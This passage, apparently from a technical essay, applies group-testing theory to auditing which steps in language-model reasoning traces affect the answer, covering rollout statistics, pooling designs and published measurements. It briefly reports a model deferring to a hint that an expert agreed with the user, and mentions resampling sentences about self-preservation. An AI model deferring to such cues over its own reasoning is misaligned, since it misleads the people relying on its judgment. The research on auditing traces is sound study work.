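The values of z depend on the error rates the auditor accepts. For a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none and a 10% chance of missing a real one, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 1.28. At these error rates, telling 90% from 60% takes about 42 rollouts per set, while telling 90% from 80% takes about 266. With 100 rollouts per set, the smallest fall from 90% that the auditor can detect at the same error rates is about 18 percentage points.

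Resampling may need more rollouts than the formula gives, because only replacements with a different meaning count. If one in five qualifies, the auditor needs 210 rollouts to get 42 useful ones. The removed idea can also return later in the trace. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until it no longer did, which took about one to four rounds for sentences about self-preservation, the easiest type to remove. The model has to write another continuation for each extra round.

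The number of sharp falls also depends on the threshold. Ko and colleagues counted a fall as sharp only if it exceeded 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error, a total of 18 to 24 points. Raising the 10 points to 20 cut the number of sharp falls from 709 to 202.

Even the stricter rules can produce false alarms when the auditor makes many comparisons. If the true success rate stays at 50%, the 10-point rule wrongly flags a fall at about 0.3% of positions, or roughly three in 1,000 tokens. Ko and colleagues therefore ran fresh rollouts from just before and just after the first flagged token in each incorrect trace. With Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the rollouts from before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those from after it. With Qwen3-4B on the same set, the figures were 38% and 36%, although only four traces qualified.

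More rollouts don't always give a clear yes or no. Bulut took 148 cases in which one, two or three of four rollouts had succeeded and ran four more for each. After eight rollouts, 55 cases had at most two successes and 38 had at least six, but the other 55 had three to five. Standard group testing treats every item as either defective or not, while a reasoning step may only lower the answer rate from 70% to 50%.

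### Errors in a chain of tests

Mistakes do more damage in an adaptive search, because each result decides what the auditor tests next. Suppose exactly one of 144 steps is important and the auditor searches for it by repeated halving, which takes up to eight tests. If each test is right 90% of the time, all eight are right only 43% of the time. After one wrong result, the auditor discards the half that contains the important step and runs the remaining tests on the other half.

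To be right on all eight tests 95% of the time, the auditor needs an error rate of about 0.6% per test. For a fall from 90% to 60%, that raises the number of rollouts per set from 42 to about 108. The eight tests then take about 860 rollouts, plus one shared set on the unaltered trace.

Testing each step separately also requires a stricter false-alarm threshold for each test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who tests 144 steps would expect about seven false alarms. To reduce the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, with a 10% chance of missing the important step, the auditor needs about 96 rollouts per test, or 13,800 in all. The adaptive search therefore still needs about 16 times fewer rollouts, close to its 18-fold saving in tests. More rollouts reduce random error but don't correct a biased test. If a token limit makes a step look important when it isn't, more rollouts with the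 same limit will make the wrong result look more certain.

### Why fewer tests may not save as many tokens

If each test deletes steps and then forces the model to answer immediately, all tests generate about the same number of tokens, so running a tenth as many tests saves about nine tenths of the generated tokens. If the model can keep reasoning after the deletion, the saving is harder to predict, because the model may write more to replace ten missing steps than to replace one.

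With resampling, the number of tokens saved depends on where the important step is. Suppose the auditor repeatedly halves the trace, using 100 rollouts at each of eight cut points. The search takes about 2.9 million tokens if the important step is near the beginning, because most of the cuts are then early, and about 420,000 if it is near the end. These are about a tenth and one seventy-second of the tokens needed to test every sentence. An adaptive search has to finish each test before starting the next, so it may save tokens without saving much time.

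An auditor who wants to know which kinds of sentence matter can spread the rollouts over many traces instead. In a study of how a model judged job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. If the traces are equally long, this takes five times as many tokens as running 100 rollouts per sentence on one trace. It gives reliable averages for types of sentence, but little information about any particular sentence in a given trace.

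### Measured costs in training

Researchers also use counterfactual tests in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. One reward for a whole attempt doesn't show which steps earned it, so researchers test individual steps and use the results to adjust the training signal. When Khandoga and colleagues masked five to seven spans per solution, training took 32% to 74% longer, depending on the model.

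Running new continuations takes more computing time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a software engineering agent by returning to up to four decisions in each attempt, trying a different action and letting the agent finish. This raised training time from 188 to 321 hours on H100 processors, although the extra continuations made up only about 35% of the generated tokens. In a profile of one batch, restoring the saved software environments took 36 seconds and running the continuations took 28, so a token count would have excluded the largest source of added time. On a smaller budget, the method's advantage over ordinary training disappeared when restoring and replaying took four times as long.

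Li, Wang and colleagues also compared testing more decisions with testing each decision more often. With four continuations per attempt, the agent solved 36.2% of tasks when they used one continuation at each of four decisions, 35.8% with two at each of two decisions, and 35.0% with all four at one decision. This is weak evidence for testing more decisions, because each result comes from a single training run and repeated runs of the full experiment typically varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The finding also applies poorly to auditing, because training can average noisy results over thousands of attempts, but an auditor who has to explain one trace needs a reliable result for each step.

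Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, reduce the cost by testing only some decisions. Their system predicts the value d of every decision, then tests each one with probability q. A test gives a noisy measurement D, and the system corrects its prediction to d + (D − d)/q. If it doesn't test the decision, it keeps d. The estimate is right on average, with variance

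$$\frac{\sigma^2}{q} + \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)(d - \Delta)^2,$$

where Δ is the true value and σ² is the variance of one measurement. Better predictions shrink the second term but not the first. At q = 0.05, the first term is 20 times the variance of a single test. Even with selective testing, training generated 1.88 times as many tokens as ordinary training on the same work and used 2.03 times as much computation.

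Meng and colleagues set q, the chance of testing a decision, in proportion to the square root of the ratio between the decision's weight and the compute needed to test it. The weight is larger when the prediction is uncertain and when an error would have more effect on training. If an auditor applied this rule to resampling with equal weights for all sentences, the last sentence would be 12 times as likely to be tested as the first, because testing it takes 1/144 as much compute. In an artificial task with known answers, selective testing cut the typical error from 0.116 for predictions alone to 0.067. Giving every decision the same chance of a test did slightly better on this measure, at 0.065. The weighted rule helped only with the error in the training update, which it reduced by 7%.

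## How group testing finds a few items among many

Group testing reduces the number of tests in an audit, but not the rollouts per test or the length of each rollout. Its basic theory assumes that a pool is positive exactly when it contains an important step, and that results are never wrong. To make the arithmetic concrete, this section uses a trace of 144 steps, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, and assumes that five steps are important. The next section covers how many steps matter in real traces.

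### The counting bound

A yes-or-no test has two possible results, so T tests have 2^T possible patterns of results. If two different sets of important steps would produce the same pattern, the auditor can't tell them apart. Every possible set therefore needs its own pattern. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k important steps from n, so

$$2^T \ge \binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad T \ge \log_2 \binom{n}{k}.$$

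If exactly five of 144 steps matter (n = 144, k = 5), there are 481,008,528 possible sets of important steps. Twenty-eight tests can produce only 268,435,456 patterns of results, while 29 can produce 536,870,912. No method can therefore guarantee the right answer with fewer than 29 tests, whereas testing each step separately takes 144. The lower bound is still 29 if the auditor only knows that at most five steps matter, because that adds fewer than 18 million sets.

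This counting bound applies to both adaptive and nonadaptive searches, and accepting some risk of error doesn't lower it much. Aldridge and colleagues show that the chance of finding exactly the right set with T tests is at most 2^T divided by C(n, k). In the example, that limit is 56% with 28 tests, 7% with 25 and 0.2% with 20.

The bound also shows that a yes-or-no test is most useful when both results are equally likely, because it then gives one bit of information, the maximum. A test of one randomly chosen step is negative about 97% of the time, so it gives only about 0.22 bits. A test of 18 random steps pooled together is positive about half the time, so it gives almost a full bit.

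When the number of important steps, k, is much smaller than the total number of steps, n, the lower bound on the number of tests is roughly k log₂(n/k), plus at most 1.44k. If a trace doubles from 144 to 288 steps and still has five important ones, the bound rises by only about five tests, while testing every step individually takes another 144.

### Binary splitting

Sobel and Groll introduced a practical way to get near this bound in 1959. The auditor finds one important step at a time by repeated halving:

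1. Test all the remaining steps together. If the result is negative, stop.
2. If it is positive, test half of them.
3. If that half is positive, keep it. If it is negative, keep the other half, which must contain an important step.
4. Keep halving until one step is left. That step is important.
5. Set it aside, along with every step that has appeared in a negative pool, and start again with the rest.

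Suppose a trace has 16 steps, and steps 6 and 11 are important. The search then goes as follows:

| Test | Pool | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | Positive | At least one step is important |
| 2 | 1–8 | Positive | One is in 1–8 |
| 3 | 1–4 | Negative | Steps 1–4 don't matter, so one is in 5–8 |
| 4 | 5–6 | Positive | One is in 5–6 |
| 5 | 5 | Negative | Step 6 is important |
| 6 | 7–16 | Positive | There is another in 7–16 |
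| 7 | 7–11 | Positive | One is in 7–11 |
| 8 | 7–9 | Negative | One is in 10–11 |
| 9 | 10 | Negative | Step 11 is important |
| 10 | 12–16 | Negative | No others are left |

The search takes 10 tests instead of 16. The auditor always tests the earlier half first, so each round finds the earliest important step that remains and clears everything before it. As a result, every pool is an unbroken stretch of the trace, and the auditor can use resampling or forced answers as well as deletion.

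In a trace of 144 steps, finding each important step takes at most nine tests: one on all the remaining steps, then eight that each halve the candidates. Finding five important steps takes at most 45 tests, plus one to confirm that there are no more. The auditor doesn't need to know the number of important steps, k, in advance.

This procedure wastes its early tests. With five important steps in the trace, a random half contains at least one of them 97% of the time, so testing it gives little information. In 1972, Hwang fixed this by starting with smaller groups. The method needs an upper limit k on the number of important steps. It tests a group of 2^a steps, where

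$$a = \left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{n-k+1}{k} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. If the group is negative, the auditor discards all of it. If it is positive, the auditor finds one important step in it by halving and reduces k by one. The auditor then recalculates the group size for the steps that remain. Once n is no more than 2k − 2, the auditor tests the remaining steps one by one.

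For 144 steps and k = 5, the formula gives a first group of 16. In one worst case, every group is positive and the halving never clears any other steps. The groups then have 16, 32, 32, 64 and 128 steps, and the five searches take 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8 tests. The total is 32, three more than the counting bound. With at least two important steps, Hwang's method needs at most k − 1 tests above the bound. For large problems with few important items, Allemann later cut the excess to about a quarter of a test per item, so there is little room for improvement in the ideal case.

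### Choosing every pool in advance

A nonadaptive design avoids the waiting between tests that Hwang's method requires. Researchers write it as a matrix with one row per test and one column per step, with a 1 wherever that test's pool contains that step. The auditor then uses the full set of results to work out which steps are important, a process called decoding.

The simplest decoding rule is to rule out every step that appears in a negative pool and treat the rest as important. Aldridge and colleagues illustrate it with seven items and five pools:

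| Pool | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 6 | Negative |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 7 | Positive |
| 3 | 1, 5 | Negative |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | Positive |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | Positive |

The negative pools rule out items 1, 3, 5 and 6, leaving 2, 4 and 7. Under a second rule, called definite defectives, an item is defective if it is the only one left in a positive pool. This identifies item 2 from pool 4 and item 4 from pool 5. Item 7 remains uncertain, because items 2 and 4 already explain pool 2's positive result. The second rule treats item 7 as non-defective because defective items are rare.

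When results are reliable, the first rule finds every important step but may also include some unimportant ones, while the second includes only important steps but may miss some. An auditor who plans to check a shortlist afterwards would therefore do better with the first rule.

The auditor can choose the pools at random, putting each step in each pool with probability p. A pool rules out a given unimportant step if it contains that step and none of the k important ones, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. After T tests, the expected number of unimportant steps still on the list is

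$$(n-k)\left(1 - p(1-p)^k\right)^T.$$

The best choice is p = 1/(k + 1). With five important steps, each pool then contains 24 steps on average and has a 6.7% chance of ruling out any particular unimportant step. Getting exactly the right list 95% of the time takes about 115 tests, which is not much better than 144, partly because some steps end up in few pools by chance. If the auditor puts every step in exactly 12 randomly chosen pools, the number of tests falls to roughly 85.

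These designs require a guess at k, the number of important steps, but the guess can be rough. For large n, the ruling-out rule needs about 36% more random pools when the guess is half the true number, and about 21% more when it is twice the true number, than when the guess is correct.

### A design that never fails

A carefully constructed design can remove the risk of a bad random draw. A matrix is k-disjunct if, for any step and any k others, some pool contains that step and none of the k others. If at most k steps are important, every unimportant step appears in at least one negative pool, so the ruling-out rule always identifies exactly the important steps.

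Kautz and Singleton showed how to build such designs from error-correcting codes. In the example, each of the 144 steps gets its own pair of whole numbers (a, b), both between 0 and 12, which allows 169 pairs. There are six batches of 13 pools, and the batches are numbered x = 0 to 5. In batch x, each step goes in the pool whose number is the remainder when a + bx is divided by 13.

Every step is in six pools, and any two steps share a pool in at most one batch, for much the same reason that two different straight lines cross at most once. Five important steps can therefore make at most five of an unimportant step's pools positive, so at least one of its pools is negative, which rules that step out. The design takes 78 tests and works no matter which five steps are important.

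A guarantee like this requires more tests as k grows. A k-disjunct design needs at least 0.864(k + 1)² tests or n tests, whichever is smaller. With 144 steps and k = 12, it needs 144 tests, while Hwang's adaptive method needs at most 63.

Accepting a small chance of failure avoids this rapid growth. Aldridge and colleagues describe random designs that need barely more tests than the counting bound when n is very large and k grows no faster than about n^0.41. Getting that close to the bound takes more elaborate decoding than either of the two rules above. These results apply as n tends to infinity, so they are a poor guide to a trace of 144 steps.

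### Fewer tests or fewer rounds

An auditor can get many of the benefits of both approaches by testing in two rounds. Suppose the auditor shuffles the 144 steps, splits them into nine pools of 16, and tests each pool, then repeats this twice, for 27 tests in all. An unimportant step remains a candidate only if all three of its pools contain an important step. This happens about 8% of the time, so about 11 unimportant steps remain on average, along with the five important ones. Testing those 16 steps individually brings the total to about 43 tests.

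| Method for 144 steps, five of them important | Tests | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Test every step | 144 | 1 |
| Kautz and Singleton's design | 78 | 1 |
| Dorfman's method with pools of six | At most 54 | 2 |
| Three shuffles, then individual tests | About 43 on average | 2 |
| Repeated binary splitting | At most 46 | Up to 46 |
| Hwang's method | At most 32 | Up to 32 |
| Counting bound | At least 29 | Any number |

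If a round takes ten minutes no matter how many tests it contains, Hwang's method could take more than five hours, while the three shuffles and individual tests take 20 minutes. The shuffles need about a third more tests, so the better choice depends on whether computation or time is scarcer. The shuffles also produce pools of scattered steps, so the auditor has to delete, mask or corrupt steps rather than resample them.

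### Tests that are sometimes wrong

The simplest model of unreliable tests is symmetric noise, where every result has the same probability ρ of being wrong. A test then gives at most 1 − h(ρ) bits, where

$$h(\rho) = -\rho\log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

Dividing the counting bound by 1 − h(ρ) gives the approximate minimum number of tests for a reliable answer. In the example, the minimum rises from 29 to 41 when 5% of results are wrong, and to 55 when 10% are wrong.

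One-sided errors require fewer extra tests. If 10% of the pools without an important step wrongly test positive, and no other results are wrong, the minimum is about 38 tests. The minimum is the same if instead 10% of the pools with an important step wrongly test negative, but the two kinds of error affect decoding very differently.

When the only errors are false positives, a negative result still proves that every step in the pool is unimportant. The ruling-out rule therefore still works, but with a 10% error rate it needs about 11% more random pools. A single false negative, however, can remove an important step from the list. In the 78-test design, each important step is in six pools and stays on the list only if all six test positive. With a 10% false-negative rate, that happens 53% of the time.

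A more tolerant rule keeps a step if enough of its pools are positive, even if a few are negative. Aldridge and colleagues report a guarantee for this rule under symmetric noise, with the number of tests growing in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the probability that a result is wrong. Noise therefore multiplies the number of tests by about 1.6 when 10% of results are wrong and by four when 25% are.

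An auditor can also make each test more reliable by running more rollouts. Suppose each important step lowers the share of original answers from 90% to 60%. For a 95% chance that all 32 of Hwang's tests are right, each test needs about 146 rollouts, or about 4,700 in total. With 42 rollouts per test, about 5% of negative pools test positive and 10% of positive pools test negative. At those error rates, the theoretical minimum is about 47 tests, or about 2,000 rollouts. No practical method is certain to reach that minimum at this size, but the gap suggests that many less reliable tests with careful decoding could need fewer rollouts in total than a few very reliable ones.

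Some results are inconclusive rather than wrong. If this happens at random, the auditor can repeat those tests. When a share ξ of tests is inconclusive, the number of tests needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − ξ). In Bulut's experiment, 55 of 148 cases were still in the middle range after eight rollouts. If that rate applied to pooled tests, the auditor would need about 1.6 times as many. But repeating a test won't give a clear result for a step whose true effect is moderate.

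Errors can also depend on what is in the pool. In the dilution model, each important item goes undetected with probability ϑ, so a pool with ℓ important items tests positive with probability 1 − ϑ^ℓ. If ϑ is 0.3, a pool with one important item tests positive 70% of the time, and a pool with two, 91%. In this model, extra important items always make a positive result more likely. That may not hold for reasoning steps that cancel each other out, and a later section covers methods for such interactions.

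### Tests that return a number

A test that counts the important steps in a pool gives more information than one that returns only yes or no. If the auditor knows that five steps are important and finds two in the first half of the trace, the other three must be in the second half. A yes-or-no test would show only that the first half has at least one important step, so the second half might have none.

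With five important steps in the trace, a count of those in a pool can be anything from zero to five. Some of these six values are much more likely than others, so the best pool, half the trace, gives about 2.2 bits per test instead of the 2.6 bits that equally likely values would give. Counting lowers the minimum for the example from 29 tests to 14.

Interventions on a trace don't return a count, but they do return a size: the fall in the share of rollouts that give the original answer. If the effects of separate steps add up, the result of test t is

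$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ti}\, w_i,$$

where w_i is the effect of step i, and x_ti is 1 if step i is in the pool and 0 otherwise. Finding a few large effects from a small number of such sums is the problem of compressed sensing, a close relative of group testing.

Effects on an answer often can't add up in this way. If deleting either of two steps lowers the share of rollouts that give the original answer from 90% to 30%, deleting both can't lower it by 120 percentage points. The size of an effect is also harder to measure than whether there is one. If the share falls from 90% to 60%, and each is measured with 100 rollouts, the measured fall has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is enough to hide a small second effect in the same pool.

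In threshold group testing, a pool tests positive if the share of important items in it is above an upper threshold and negative if the share is below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, the result may be positive or negative. This could describe a trace in which no single step is enough to change the answer, but several steps together are.

### When pooling stops saving tests

All these savings shrink as important steps become more common. Suppose each step is important with probability β, independently of the others. The simplest pooled search tests two steps together. If the result is negative, neither step is important. If it is positive, the auditor tests the first step alone. If that step is unimportant, the second must be important; otherwise, the second goes back among the untested steps.

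This procedure takes 2 − (1 − β)² tests on average and settles 2 − β steps. Testing steps individually takes one test per step, so pairing saves tests only if

$$2 - (1-\beta)^2 < 2 - \beta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta < (1-\beta)^2.$$

The two sides are equal at a prevalence of β = (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%. In 1960, Peter Ungar proved that above this prevalence, no adaptive method needs fewer tests on average than individual testing. Aldridge and colleagues confirm the threshold but credit the result to Fischer, Klasner and Wegener.

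The limit is similar for a method that must find every important step with certainty. Riccio and Colbourn proved that, when there are many items, individual testing is best once 36.9% of them are defective, and researchers conjecture that the true limit is one third. The guaranteed savings become small well before that limit. In the worst case, a binary splitting method like Hwang's takes about 51% as many tests as individual testing when 10% of steps are important, 80% when 20% are, and 95% when 30% are.

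Nonadaptive designs have a stricter limit. Matthew Aldridge proved that if the prevalence stays fixed as n grows, any nonadaptive design with fewer than n tests has a chance of error that never falls below some positive constant. This is because some steps will be hidden. A step is hidden if every pool that contains it also contains another important step, since those pools are then positive whether or not the step matters. At a prevalence of 5%, a step that appears in three pools of 16 steps each has at least a 15% chance of being hidden.

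This is consistent with the 78-test design, which works only if at most five steps are important. If each of 144 steps independently had a 3.5% chance of being important, more than a third of traces would have more than five. But Aldridge and colleagues note that the proven minimum error is very small when the prevalence is below about 10%. An auditor who can tolerate occasional mistakes may still manage with fewer than n fixed tests on a trace of ordinary length.

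### Pooled questions to a verifier

The closest direct application to reasoning steps is *poolcheck* (hinanohart, 2026), a small open-source program from May 2026. It uses group testing to find mistakes in a trace with fewer calls to a verifier, such as a second language model that checks the reasoning. Each call checks whether any step in a pool contains a mistake, and the program works out from the results which steps are probably wrong.

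The published results come from a simulated verifier and 32-step traces with one mistake each. They use the F1 score, which is 1 if the program flags only the faulty step and lower if it misses that step or flags others. With a perfect verifier, 16 pooled questions gave an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 1.00 for 32 individual questions. The counting bound for this case is five tests, but the program's score with five random pools was 0.03.

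A second simulation used a verifier that missed 40% of mistakes and raised a false alarm 10% of the time. Individual questions scored 0.26, while 16 pooled questions scored 0.39 and 24 scored 0.58. Pooling did better partly because it can compare several answers about the same step, while the individual method asked about each step only once. With one question per step, a 10% false-alarm rate produces about three false alarms among the 31 correct steps in each trace.

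These results don't show that pooling works for causal audits. *poolcheck* doesn't alter the trace or rerun the reasoning model, so it looks for steps that are wrong rather than steps that affect the answer. No published study seems to have tested these pool designs by intervening on real reasoning traces.

Even for finding mistakes, the simulation assumes that a verifier is as accurate on a pool of steps as on a single step. A real language model might miss more mistakes when it checks many steps at once. The program includes a command that measures this difference, but hinanohart released the program without running the command on a real verifier.

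## How many steps matter

The worked examples assumed that five of 144 steps, or about 3.5%, are important. Published measurements of this share in real traces range from zero to more than 90%. Pooling would save most of the tests at the low end and none at the high end. Much of the spread comes from researchers asking different questions about a trace, and some probably comes from faulty measurement.

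### Cutting off the end of a trace

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of a trace can be cut from the end with the model still answering correctly. They gave four reasoning models 60 grade-school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, and sampled three traces per problem from each model. Of the 2,520 traces, 1,880 reached the correct answer. For each of these, they kept only the first step, then the first two, and so on, and made the model answer each time. If a trace has n steps and c is the smallest number of opening steps that gives the correct answer, the share that can be cut is 1 − c/n.

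The average share ranged from 61% for the small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, on MATH-500 to 93% for QwQ-32B on GSM8K. The share fell on harder problems. MATH-500 grades difficulty from 1 to 5, and the four models could lose between 72% and 95% of their steps at level 1, but between 46% and 85% at level 5. The average c rose from at most five steps at level 1 to between 16 and 32 at level 5.

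These shares probably overstate how much unnecessary reasoning the models wrote. In six of the eight model and problem-set pairs, the median value of c was one, the smallest value the test allows. Zhai and colleagues never forced an answer with no steps, so when c is one, we can't tell whether the first step helped or the model could have answered from the question alone. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), another truncation study, excludes traces if the model answers correctly with no reasoning or if the full trace raises its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

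The model may also complete the missing work itself. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-4o-mini and told it to rely only on the text, the shares dropped to between 31% and 60%. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on MATH-500, the share dropped from 91% to 31%.

A large value of c doesn't show that many steps matter, either. In one 45-step trace on converting between number bases, DeepSeek-R1 needed all 45 steps before a forced answer was correct, and the researchers conclude that every step contributed. But the test shows only that the answer wasn't available earlier, so many of the first 44 steps could still be unnecessary. The first c steps are a sufficient set, so the smallest sufficient set has at most c steps.

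Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to training. Developers usually reward a correct answer and ignore the length of the trace, so another attempt at progress can only help. In their mathematical model, no strategy that stops after a finite expected number of steps is optimal. The model leaves out the chance that extra reasoning introduces errors, but the argument suggests that the sparsity of today's traces is partly due to this reward. If developers penalized length, traces would probably become denser and pooling would save fewer tests.

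### Removing one step at a time

The same researchers also deleted one step at a time and forced the model to answer from the remaining steps. Only 205 of 11,549 deletions (1.8%) changed the answer. The table compares this with the truncation results.

| Model | Steps the model can lose from the end: GSM8K | MATH-500 | Steps that change the answer when deleted alone: GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
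| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 69% | 0% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 91% | 3% | 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68% | 61% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |

For DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, none of 698 deletions changed the answer. The model may still have used some of the deleted steps, because deletion leaves every other copy of the same information in place. On 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model, Zhai and colleagues forced answers from the last few steps alone. The final 5% of the trace was enough every time for QwQ-32B and at least 96% of the time for DeepSeek-R1, though these endings may contain little more than the answer. A short opening is often enough too, so the two ends of a trace can substitute for each other, in which case deleting one step from either end doesn't change the answer.

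A made-up trace of ten steps shows how much the measures can differ. Steps 1 to 3 calculate the answer, steps 4 to 6 calculate it again by another method, and steps 7 to 10 are comments. Assume the model needs one complete calculation to answer and can't repair one that has lost a step.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many steps can the model lose from the end? | Seven of ten |
| How many steps change the answer when deleted alone? | None |
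| How few steps are enough by themselves? | Three of ten |

All three answers are right, and an auditor could report the trace as 30% important or 0% important depending on the question. Deleting one step at a time gives the lowest count because it misses steps that can substitute for each other. The model's answer changes only if the auditor breaks both calculations, for example by deleting steps 1 and 4 together. Nikankin and colleagues studied the last question on real traces. The core sets found by their best method contained, on average, 18% to 31% of the steps up to the point where the model's answer was available.

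### Necessity from 0.1% to 91%

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran single-step deletion on 16 models and six tasks, with up to 500 examples per task. They removed one sentence from the model's reasoning, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. Their necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer.

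GPT-5.4 scored 0.1% on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and 9% on GSM8K. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5% on GSM8K. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88% on both tasks. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, scored 91% and 93% on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their reasoning steps.

Pooling would be pointless if nine in ten steps mattered. But Zhai and colleagues found that, on the same kind of problem, 0% of steps mattered for DeepSeek-R1 and 4% for its 7-billion-parameter distillation. Model size is unlikely to explain the gap between these figures and nine in ten.

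The sentiment results suggest a simpler explanation. In a companion test, Basu and Chakraborty gave each model the review and a single sentence of its reasoning. With only two possible answers, guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched 1.6% of the time and the two DeepSeek models matched 44% and 40% of the time. Many replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read, so the program counted them as changed. On GSM8K, the program takes the last number in a reply, so a reply that stopped mid-calculation would also count as changed.

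Basu and Chakraborty caught one error of this kind on a task of sorting news stories by topic, where correcting the program cut Claude Opus's measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Their protocol also has no control in which the model answers again with every sentence in place, so it doesn't measure how often the answer would have changed anyway. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence that any trace is dense.

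The low scores raise a different question. A model with 0.1% necessity may be ignoring its steps, or it may have several routes to the answer, so that losing one step never matters. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out the second possibility with a redundancy bound. Suppose a model has r separate routes, each sufficient for the answer. Removing one step damages at most 1/r of the routes, so they argue that

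$$\text{necessity} \le \frac{1}{r}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad r \le \frac{1}{\text{necessity}}.$$

For GPT-5.4, 1/0.001 is 1,000. They take this to mean that the model would need at least 1,000 routes to judge a review, which is absurd, so they conclude that its steps must be decorative.

The argument fails because the inequality gives an upper limit on the number of routes, not a lower one. The model has at most 1,000 routes, so it could have only two or three. Two are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because damage to one leaves the other intact. The ten-step trace has two routes, so the bound allows a necessity of up to 50%, but the true value is 0%. A low score can mean either that the model ignores a step or that the trace duplicates it.

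Removing all the reasoning at once separates them better. Basu and Chakraborty compared accuracy with and without reasoning on 100 examples per model and task. Reasoning made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on sentiment, but it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 55 percentage points, even though only 4% of the sentences there were individually necessary. A pool of all the GSM8K steps would therefore test positive, although nearly every step would test negative alone. The scoring problem may also affect some of these comparisons, since Kimi-K2.5 scored only 3% on sentiment without reasoning, far below chance.

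### Scores that give credit to substitutes

The true-thinking score that Zhao and colleagues developed averages a step's necessity and sufficiency, so it should miss fewer substitutes.

Even so, most steps scored very low. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. In a 144-step trace, that would be about nine steps above 0.3, three of them above 0.7.

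The lower threshold is better for an audit. A perfect substitute, with a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, scores 0.5. A step needs an effect of more than 0.4 in both tests to score above 0.7, so the 2.3% figure excludes the steps that this score can detect but simple deletion can't.

The steps below 0.3 also have very small effects on average. The 2.3% of steps above 0.7 and the 4.1% between 0.3 and 0.7 contribute at least 0.028 to the mean of about 0.03, so the remaining steps average below 0.01. This is encouraging for pooling, because a pool of 20 steps with moderate effects might change the answer even when no single step was important.

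Zhao and colleagues found similar distributions on other mathematics sets and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions for which they used GPT-5 to write subtly wrong versions of each step. Results varied more among larger and newer models. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps scored close to zero for Qwen3.6-35B, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most steps in the last two models' traces had at least some effect, so whether those traces count as sparse depends on how large an effect the auditor cares about.

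No score obviously separates the steps a model uses from the steps it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues measured the average difference in a small Nemotron model's internal activity between steps with positive scores and steps that scored zero, then added that difference to the activity at a chosen step to make the model rely on it more. Differences taken from steps scoring below 0.03 had a negligible effect. Above that, the effect grew roughly in line with the score, without a sudden jump.

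### Turning points under resampling

Resampling gives some of the smallest counts of important steps. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. For Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, 1.8% of steps met this threshold on one group of mathematics problems and 2.3% on another.

Noise makes such a count difficult. Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts from each step, but detecting a change of 10 percentage points between two neighbouring steps can take about 392 from each. They solved this by looking for stretches of the trace where the chance of reaching the final answer stays level. Pooling the rollouts from a level stretch of 25 steps gives one estimate based on 1,250 rollouts, and a step counts only if the level clearly jumps there.

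Separate tests of each step flagged three to ten times as many steps as the jump method did. The researchers split the rollouts in half and used one half to check the results from the other. Between 97% and 99% of the jumps replicated, but only 10% to 36% of the flags from separate tests did. An auditor who relies on noisy single-step tests could therefore think that a trace has several times more important steps than it does. The jump method tends to undercount instead. In simulations it caught about three quarters of the 20-point jumps and half of the 15-point ones, and it can't properly count a change that builds up gradually over many steps.

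With thinking mode on, the same model had roughly 620 consequential steps in 731 traces, fewer than one per trace, although many traces were hundreds of steps long. The reasoning may still have been useful, because no single step changes the model's chance of success when it can solve the problem from anywhere in the trace. In 61% of the thinking traces, rollouts from every point were more likely than not to end in the correct answer, compared with 24% without thinking.

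A model can also depend on a step but write it again when the auditor removes it. A small k under resampling therefore means that the trace has few turning points, but the model may still use many steps.

For some traces k is zero, which can itself be informative. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 online posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the traces had at least one consequential step. When the researchers added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time. In most of the hinted traces, an auditor would find no decisive sentence, because the hint in the question had already determined the answer.

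### When a trace is sparse enough

The next table applies some of these shares to a trace of 144 steps, where individual testing takes 144 tests. It assumes that the shares hold at that length and that pooled tests obey the ideal rules.

| Assumed share of important steps | k | Counting bound | Hwang's method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
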